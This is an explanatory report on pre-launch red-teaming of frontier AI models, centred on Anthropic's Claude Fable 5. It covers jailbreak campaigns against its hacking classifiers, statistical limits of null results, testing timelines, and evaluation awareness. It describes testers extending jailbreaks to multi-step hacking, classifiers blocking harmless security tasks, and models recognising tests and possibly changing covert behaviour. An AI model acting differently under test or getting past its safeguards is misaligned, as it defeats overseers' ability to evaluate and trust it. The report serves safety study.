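# Pre-launch red-teaming of frontier AI models: its role in release decisions and in disputes with regulators

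## What is pre-launch red-teaming, and who carries it out?

Pre-launch red-teaming means attacking an AI model before its developer releases it, to learn what harm people could do with it and whether its protections work. Testers try, as an adversary would, to make the model do things its developer forbids, and they record which attempts succeed and which fail. Red-teaming is one part of pre-launch testing, which includes all the safety testing done before the public gets a model. Red-teaming matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

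Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from the US company Anthropic, is a well-documented case. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June after a US government order, and restored it on 1 July.

### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems and report the weaknesses they found.

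AI developers adopted red-teaming late. OpenAI has invited outside experts to attack its models since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise at the time. In October 2023, a US executive order defined AI red-teaming as organised testing for flaws and weak points, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The order is no longer in force, but Majumdar and colleagues still use nearly the same definition.

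Feffer, Sinha and colleagues object in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that the definition of red-teaming leaves open which behaviours to look for, who should take part and how to report the findings. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teams used to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI red teams mostly attack a finished model and ignore the people and software around it. Microsoft's red team tries to imitate real attacks on whole products, as described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Testing the whole product makes sense for frontier models, since much of the protection sits outside the model.

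### What can the model do, and how hard is it to misuse?

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about detective novels and forbids it to reveal who committed the murder. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off, so here it would test whether the chatbot can name the murderer at all. Robustness testing leaves the safeguards on and measures how much effort, skill and repetition it takes to make the chatbot reveal the name.

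A robustness test means little unless the testers know what the model can do. A chatbot that has never come across the novels can't reveal their secrets, however poor its protections. Anthropic therefore tested Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking on tasks that its older, weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. The company explains this choice in the model's *System Card* (2026), a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, limits and safeguards.

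The same document covers two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards. Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5 and tested the robustness of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the same split. When a model's training would make it refuse, developers often run capability evaluations on a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to decline harmful requests. Some evaluations also involve people, such as uplift trials, in which one group works on a task with the model, another works with only the internet, and graders compare the results.

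### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse of a model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Access limits restrict who can use the model, and monitoring checks how it is used for signs of abuse. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The publisher's classifier would check each exchange and block any that named a culprit.

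Fable 5's hacking classifiers work in two steps. First, a probe, which is a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the combined results from the probe and that model determine whether the exchange is blocked. When it is, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

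The developer also has to choose which requests a classifier blocks. After the relaunch, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The publisher could likewise block every question about the gardener, but this would annoy some readers who only wanted to know about roses.

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a chatbot is meant to keep the endings of books secret. A trick that makes it reveal the ending of only one novel is a task-specific jailbreak, while a trick that works on most or all books is a universal jailbreak. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one can do harm on a large scale without starting over for each task. A jailbreak can also fall between the two, such as a trick that works on every book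 by one author.

### A campaign from start to finish

A red-teaming campaign begins with a threat model, which states who attacks, for what purpose, and with what access, skill and effort. Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The publisher, for example, faces threats from both an impatient reader with five minutes and a rival who wants to post every ending online and has a programmer and a month to spare. Safeguards that stop the reader may not stop the rival.

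The developer derives a list of forbidden tasks from the threat model. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers turn each rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks", and the developer names the expected attacker beside it. Testers then need concrete tasks. Anthropic's tasks for Fable 5 ranged from jobs of a few steps to extended ones.

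Next the developer decides which version of the model the testers get, and each option has a cost. Ahmad and colleagues go through them:

- An early version without safeguards reveals dangerous abilities in time to influence later training, but it can be awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do.
- A version with only some safeguards allows a first test of refusals, though nobody will ever use the product in that state.
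- A nearly finished version comes closer, but may lack the policy enforcement that surrounds the public product.
- The released product has everything, and by then its users have it too.

The interface also affects how testers can attack the model. A chat window gives them the same access as an ordinary user, while an API, a connection through which programs send requests, lets them automate their attacks.

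In a manual attack, a person writes requests, reads the replies and changes approach. In an automated one, software or another AI model writes the requests. Anthropic built an attack agent from a helpful-only version of an older Claude model, gave it up to 400 turns per task, and let it go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. The two methods can also be combined, with people finding a weakness and a model writing many variations on it. People remain useful where nobody yet knows what to measure, but Feffer and colleagues found that testers under time pressure kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to provoke, which could leave harder areas untested.

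Each attempt then has to be judged a success or a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, so 13 successes in 20 attempts give a rate of 65 per cent. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another AI model, and its verdicts often depart from the standard the testers care about. Two sensible judges could disagree about whether the chatbot gives the ending away by replying "keep an eye on the gardener", so the rate depends partly on which judge is used.

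One remedy is to have a panel of judges check the results. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence had five AI models recheck every apparent success and required at least four to agree. Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models' answers become more advanced, human judges need to know more to tell whether the answers are dangerous. When testers do not find the failure they were looking for, the campaign ends in a null result.

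When testers find a vulnerability, the developer repairs the safeguards and the testers attack again, because the repair may block only the attack they reported or may introduce a new vulnerability. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this process for safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the product, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, or further training of the classifiers.

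Developers can also turn old attacks into permanent tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took its red-teamers' requests, had the language model GPT-4 write similar ones, and automatically checked whether the system refused or rewrote them.

The last stage is the write-up. OpenAI asks its testers to record each request and reply, the type of harm, and a risk rating with reasons. The test record includes notes like these, along with the protocols, logs, results, caveats and sign-offs. Developers usually publish part of the record in a system card, but no common standard sets which part. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises and found that the organisers of only three had published specific examples of harmful behaviour.

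### Who the testers are, and what they can see

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself. Internal teams can start early, know how the safeguards work, and don't require the company to share trade secrets with outsiders. But they work for the company that wants to launch the model. Ahmad and colleagues give this as a reason to bring in outside testers, who reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest and may know things the staff do not, for example about medicine or a region's politics.

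Specialist firms attack models for a fee, with whatever access the developer grants them. The model they attack may not be the one being launched. Before the Fable 5 launch, for example, the firms Anthropic hired mostly attacked a variant of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

A bug bounty offers a reward to people who find a working jailbreak. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that Anthropic uses both bounties and expert teams because bounties draw many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while specialists find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Bounty participants tend to have limited access to the system. In the Fable 5 bounty, they had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and unlike Anthropic's own attack agent, they could not rewind a conversation after a block.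 A real attacker could automate attacks, since Anthropic offers API access to its customers.

Independent evaluators are research groups that belong to neither the developer nor the government. METR, a group of AI safety researchers, examined how far Mythos 5 could automate AI research, which is a test of the model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. These groups depend on the developer for access. Anthropic gives its external evaluators model versions trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both.

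Government institutes often get the most access to models. UK AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had voluntary agreements with five developers by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

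Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models with protections ranging from none to full, documents on the design of its safeguards, and the classifiers' scores, which let testers refine an attack as they go. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and switched off account bans during the tests. OpenAI notes that real attackers have none of this. An ordinary criminal may be unable to find a jailbreak that a government team finds with such help, and a bounty program in which no one finds a jailbreak is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than the number of attempts suggests.

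### What developers do with the results

The most direct use of red-teaming is to find vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them. UK AISI reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens. Engineers see each one as good news because a tester found it before an attacker could.

Test results also help developers decide whether to release a model. Many developers have a safety framework, published rules that specify which test results require which safeguards and which bar release. Roughly, capability evaluations determine how strong the safeguards must be, and robustness tests show whether they are that strong. Anthropic describes robustness testing as essential to establishing that Fable 5 was safe enough for general release, and it uses outside evaluators' findings in its launch decisions. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI add that red-teaming needs thresholds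 specified by someone outside the company.

Companies also use red-teaming to persuade outsiders that their models are safe. Shortly after the Fable 5 launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic denied it and stressed its classifiers and extensive red-teaming, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) treats reassuring the public, governments and investors as one purpose of red-teaming, and notes that the first company to bring its models under control stands to gain commercially. Feffer and colleagues are more critical, arguing that public talk of red-teaming does more to calm regulators than to solve anything concrete, and that its use as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

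These purposes conflict. A team trying to fix a model wants to find many failures and wants colleagues to talk freely about weak spots, while a company defending a launch would prefer a short list of failures. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from older security practice that red-teaming "is not an audit," because people who mistake it for one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

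## What did testers do before Claude Fable 5 was released?

Anthropic published its test results for Fable 5 on launch day, in a system card of more than 300 pages. Five of those pages cover attempts to get past the safeguards against hacking. For most groups of testers, they list which system the group attacked, how long it spent, what it managed to do, and reasons for caution about the result.

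### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have all of Mythos 5's hacking ability. In one test of that ability, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of software. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4 per cent, far more than Opus 4.8's 8.8 per cent. Anthropic had left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the figures overstate what either model could do to an ordinary user's computer.

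Fable 5's added classifiers cover four subjects: hacking, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that users would much prefer this to an outright refusal. An attacker whose request is blocked also gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives hackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, but this is true only if the classifiers catch their requests.

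Many hacking skills serve defenders as well as attackers, so Anthropic had to decide where to draw the line. In an explanation published after the relaunch, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's systems with permission. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking.
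- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic wants to allow much of this but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, where any block is probably a mistake.

The margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions ran without switching to Opus 4.8, but security specialists constantly triggered the classifiers. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complaining that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Robustness tests don't measure how often harmless requests are blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier, which at launch had diverted most requests about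 biology and chemistry.

To train the hacking classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and added variations that resembled the jailbreaks it feared most. It then used automated attackers to generate more examples. It favoured tasks in which the model acts over many steps, because those make widespread abuse possible.

Anthropic first checked that the classifiers reacted to undisguised hacking. Fable 5 made no progress on any of four hacking evaluations when Anthropic set the system to block requests without switching models. On ExploitBench, which asks for exploits against part of the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. These results show that the classifiers recognise hacking, but a real attacker would try to disguise it.

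### The tasks and the testers

Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks for the testers, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and self-spreading programs, and compromising a target system. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if Fable 5 failed, its safeguards would be the likely reason.

This choice also let Anthropic use Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 in some tests, since both models could do the tasks. But results on tasks that Opus 4.6 can handle are weak evidence of whether someone could access the abilities that only Mythos-class models have, which are the reason for the extra safeguards.

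The company expected the classifiers to withstand several days of non-stop attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect. It promised to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

Gray Swan, a company that hosts competitions to attack AI models, ran the bounties. Three security firms (Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE), an unnamed partner and UK AISI attacked the safeguards separately. The table shows the results Anthropic reported.

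| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones | Did not involve Fable 5; no API access |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak | Vetting and a short run limited the number of attempts |
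| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 and older models | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks on Fable 5, 73% on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 | Short, mostly simple tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak | Did not attack Fable 5 itself |
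| 10a Labs | Same Opus 4.8 variant | About 20 hours | No success | One task, established methods |
| ALICE | Same Opus 4.8 variant | No figure given | Completed no task; found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests | Unknown effort |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with no harmful request | Single requests only |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking queries; later, some multi-step actions | Testing unfinished at release |

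### The bug bounties

The largest number in the table comes from the public bounty, but it is indirect evidence about Fable 5. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind the same classifier that Fable 5 uses but a different probe, because each probe is specific to one model. Anthropic trained both probes on the same data and believes the two systems are similar. Opus 4.8 also has its own trained refusals, so an attack that fails on it might work on Fable 5, and vice versa.

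Dividing 1,000 hours by 100,000 attempts gives 36 seconds per attempt, so most were probably quick tries. Anthropic estimated the hours, describing them as "on the order of" 1,000 in the system card but "over 1,000 hours" in the launch announcement. The rules allowed participants to use extra software and other AI models, provided that the model under attack did the essential reasoning. Both successful jailbreaks unlocked simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each needed work specific to its task.

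The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but drew only a fiftieth as many attempts, and none succeeded. A bounty pays only for success, so testers have little reason to keep attacking a model that nobody has broken. To keep them interested, Anthropic continued the work but paid them by the hour.

### The automated attacker

The cleanest comparison between models comes from Anthropic's own attack agent, which tried the same kind of task on each. It completed most tasks on Opus 4.6, which has no blocking classifiers for hacking, and on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with their default safeguards, but only 5 per cent on Fable 5. SC Media gives more precise figures of 56.6 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 5.4 per cent for Fable 5. Since Fable 5 is the more capable model, its lower figure must come from its safeguards.

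Anthropic does not regard the remaining 5 per cent as a sign of significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The easiest amounted to encrypting files on a remote server. It also said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

The figure may overstate how well the classifiers work, though. Anthropic built the agent while working to improve them, and it had used attacks from its automated red-teamers as training data. The classifiers may therefore be better at stopping this kind of attacker than one who takes a different approach, and the human testers are a useful check on that.

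### The outside firms and UK AISI

Trajectory Labs got furthest among the named firms. Its testers jailbroke the protected Opus 4.8 and used it to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. They had developed the jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. SC Media's summary mentions only the earlier version, which makes the result sound less relevant than it was.

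The firm also used jailbreaks to complete several simpler tasks, but those jailbreaks did not work on other tasks. It then spent about five days using a published automated technique to search for universal jailbreaks. This produced some answers to single requests and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak. The system card does not report whether anyone tried the Firefox jailbreak on Fable 5. If it worked, it would unlock a model that is far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8.

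10a Labs spent its 20 hours on a single ransomware task. It did not complete the task, but observed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation as well as to risky keywords. ALICE also completed none of its tasks, but found that the safeguards blocked some borderline requests and allowed similar ones.

The unnamed partner reported the best result for Anthropic. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, with or without the 30 public jailbreaks. The partner judged Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. But developers can prepare for techniques that are already public, and UK AISI got a different result when it developed its own.

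UK AISI attacked the same launch version of the safeguards, using manual and automated methods and probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single queries on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, the team had extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps in a row. The team could not reliably get the model to finish a long task, but it was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

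Anthropic expected the safeguards to last several days, and whether they did depends on what counts as a failure. UK AISI got answers to single queries on the first day. In the two or three days it had, it could not get the model to reliably complete long tasks, which Anthropic considers more dangerous. UK AISI called its results interim and warned against using its times to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models.

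### What testers found later

UK AISI did not finish its attack, so it is unclear whether a few more days would have produced a universal jailbreak. The institute had posted no follow-up on Fable 5's safeguards to its blog by 26 October 2026. It did publish an investigation of Mythos 5, but that concerned the model's own unsanctioned behaviour during a test. Anthropic did not give the institute the successor, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

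The jailbreak claim that Anthropic denied soon after launch did not settle the matter either. The company told SecurityWeek that the demonstration had overcome the model's conversational refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers running. Anthropic defines a true jailbreak as one that gets past the core safeguards and provides meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

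On 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned from its withdrawal, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. The relaunched model had an additional classifier, so later tests of Fable 5 involve slightly different safeguards from those that testers attacked before launch. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, and it repeated this in September. This claim is narrower than the one in June. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model, so a universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work might not qualify.

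Some of the same firms returned to attack newer models with similar protection. Opus 5's classifiers cover nearly as much harmful hacking as Fable 5's, and the firms used the same example tasks:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, with a method that Anthropic does not expect to work readily on others.
- 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and also completed none.

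Anthropic reported that Trajectory Labs spent another 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, released in September, and sent more than 6,500 requests. The firm obtained a working exploit in four sessions, though never with Fable 5.1 alone. These findings suggest the overall design resists skilled attackers well, but they are only indirect evidence about Fable 5.

Anthropic also ran its automated attacker on Fable 5 again for the September system card. It removed two tasks, added seven, improved its checks for cheating and gave every model eight runs. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were about equally robust. Because the tasks had changed, the new scores can't be used to check the original 5 per cent.

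The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked Fable 5 without using Anthropic's task list. Its study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, covers 7,826 harmful requests on many subjects. In the two types of automated attack that the institute ran on every model, attempts to get help with hacking succeeded 0.28 per cent of the time on Fable 5, compared with 9.24 per cent on Opus 4.8. Fable 5's rate for misinformation, which none of its new classifiers cover, was 21.7 per cent. The gap between its two rates is consistent with the classifiers accounting for much of its resistance to hacking requests.

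The study can't confirm this, however, because it did not separate the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals. Across all subjects, Fable 5 answered only 56.1 per cent of the attempts, against 91 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that were answered, the institute's strongest attack succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7 and 10.1 per cent. Most of Fable 5's advantage against that attack therefore came from not answering. The institute also judged written replies, whereas Anthropic's testers had to make the model carry out hacking tasks. The low hacking rate in the study therefore does not show how Fable 5 would fare in a long operation of the kind UK AISI was still attempting at launch.

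## What does it prove when testers find no way through?

No tester found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and several found no jailbreak at all. The safeguards may have no serious weakness, or the testers may have lacked the time or skill to find one. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on how easy such a weakness would be to find, but the limit holds only if the tests resemble real attacks.

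### The rule of three

Suppose testers try 20 times to make the publisher's chatbot name the murderer, and fail every time. If half of all such attempts succeeded, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be roughly one in a million, so the testers can dismiss that possibility. They can't dismiss a success rate of 10 per cent, because all 20 attempts would then fail about 12 per cent of the time. Statisticians usually set the limit at the success rate that would give a 5 per cent chance of no successes. This limit, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is about 14 per cent for 20 attempts.

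For a general formula, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so

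p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The article warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. After 30 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 10 per cent, but not a lower one.

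The private bounty for Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak, so the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts, which software can make quickly.

The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. Testers in the public bounty found no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,000 hours, so the rate could still be up to 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, testers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in another 1,000 hours of equal effort.

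The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the rule does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies below the bound, because that probability depends on what people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, recommends including such knowledge explicitly and warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting results. After 2,000 failed attempts, someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.05 per cent. Another common neutral assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, produces half that figure. For Fable 5, the relevant knowledge includes UK AISI's partial progress against the same safeguards within hours.

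Cautious bounds can also mislead when people combine them, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose testers make 300 failed attempts in each of ten categories of hacking. The rule gives a bound of 1 per cent for each category, and adding the ten bounds suggests that an attacker who tries every category once could have a 10 per cent chance of success. But all ten rates are very unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. Pooling the 3,000 failures gives a bound of about 1 per cent for the same attacker.

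### Why the real risk can exceed the bound

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but in red-teaming they rarely are. A tester with one idea may submit it in 50 slightly different wordings, and if the classifier detects the idea, all 50 fail together. If the private bounty's 2,000 submissions had come from 40 people who each did this, they would have tried only 40 ideas, and the bound would rise from 0.15 to 7.5 per cent. Similarly, the unnamed partner that tested Fable 5 tried only 30 public jailbreak techniques, so the bound on the share of techniques that work is about 10 per cent, however many requests it paired with each technique. Even this assumes that public techniques are typical of what an attacker would use.

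Attackers also learn, so their chance of success rises as they work. UK AISI's progress on Fable 5 is an example. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours of continuous work to develop, a thousand people who each spend one hour will never find it, but one person who works on it for three weeks will.

A low average success rate doesn't rule out a much higher rate among the most skilled attackers. Suppose that 1 per cent of the private bounty's submissions came from people as skilled as the best real attackers. Their 20 failures would put the upper bound on an expert's success rate at about 14 per cent, more than 90 times the bound for the whole group. One expert who succeeds is enough to cause trouble, because that person can publish the jailbreak for everyone else to use.

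Hours are therefore a poor measure of effort unless the developer also reports who spent them. The public bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours, while UK AISI's team got answers to single hacking queries within its first few hours. The comparison is imperfect because the institute usually gets more access and a single answer is an easier goal than a complete hacking task. But simply adding UK AISI's hours to the total would barely change the bound and would omit the most informative finding.

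The bound also covers only attackers with the same tools as the testers, so the bounty figures don't apply to anyone who automates attacks through the API. A null result would be stronger evidence if the testers had more access than a real attacker has.

Testers in the public bounty spent their 1,000 hours attacking a stand-in, which is a further weakness. Failed attacks on one system, however many, give no bound for another unless the developer can also show that the two would respond alike.

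### How long do outside testers get?

Learning, automation and adaptation take days or weeks, so the length of the testing period limits what testers can do. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked samples by hand. The list leaves out models with no disclosed period, so the periods it includes may not be typical. The table adds later cases, including one from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

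| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
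| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Three days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

METR and SecureBio measured what the models could do, Apollo looked for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI spent its time on Fable 5 attacking the safeguards. All of them had to reach conclusions within the time the developer allowed.

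The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. None of the testing periods in the table is that long, though METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before release. If a team finds jailbreaks at a steady rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on that rate of one a day after three days without a jailbreak, and about one every seven working days after 20 business days without one.

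Testers spend part of their time preparing. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, according to miclchen, and UK AISI had to adapt its methods substantially for the long tasks it tried on Fable 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

Some models are released without certain outside tests. Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 but gave it to similar US organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic had paused some external hacking evaluations after Mythos 5 misbehaved in one of the institute's tests, but eWeek said it was unclear why the institute could test the older model and not the newer one.

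### Models that recognise a test

A test can also miss a problem because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model in several ways which kind each record was. They scored the answers using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

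The scores measure what models can do when asked, which is probably more than they do unprompted. Asking may itself raise suspicion, and the researchers could not check whether the models answered honestly. The real-use records came from public sources and may not match any developer's traffic.

Developers also look for unprompted signs that a model has noticed a test, sometimes by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In a test involving a dangerous prescription, Mythos 5 wrote that the situation was "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour would be. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the high setting. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of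 being tested significantly more than earlier models.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic developed a method that translates a model's internal activity into text, and *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects its results. Signs of recognition appeared in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16 per cent of a test for destructive coding, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared this method with two others, and their results agreed only weakly. The methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be unreliable.

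A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo found that suppressing a model's reasoning about tests increased its covert misbehaviour, while adding such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites both this result and an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and saw at most small effects on the models' answers. Anthropic dampened the internal signals of test recognition in Mythos 5 and observed generally limited changes in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities.

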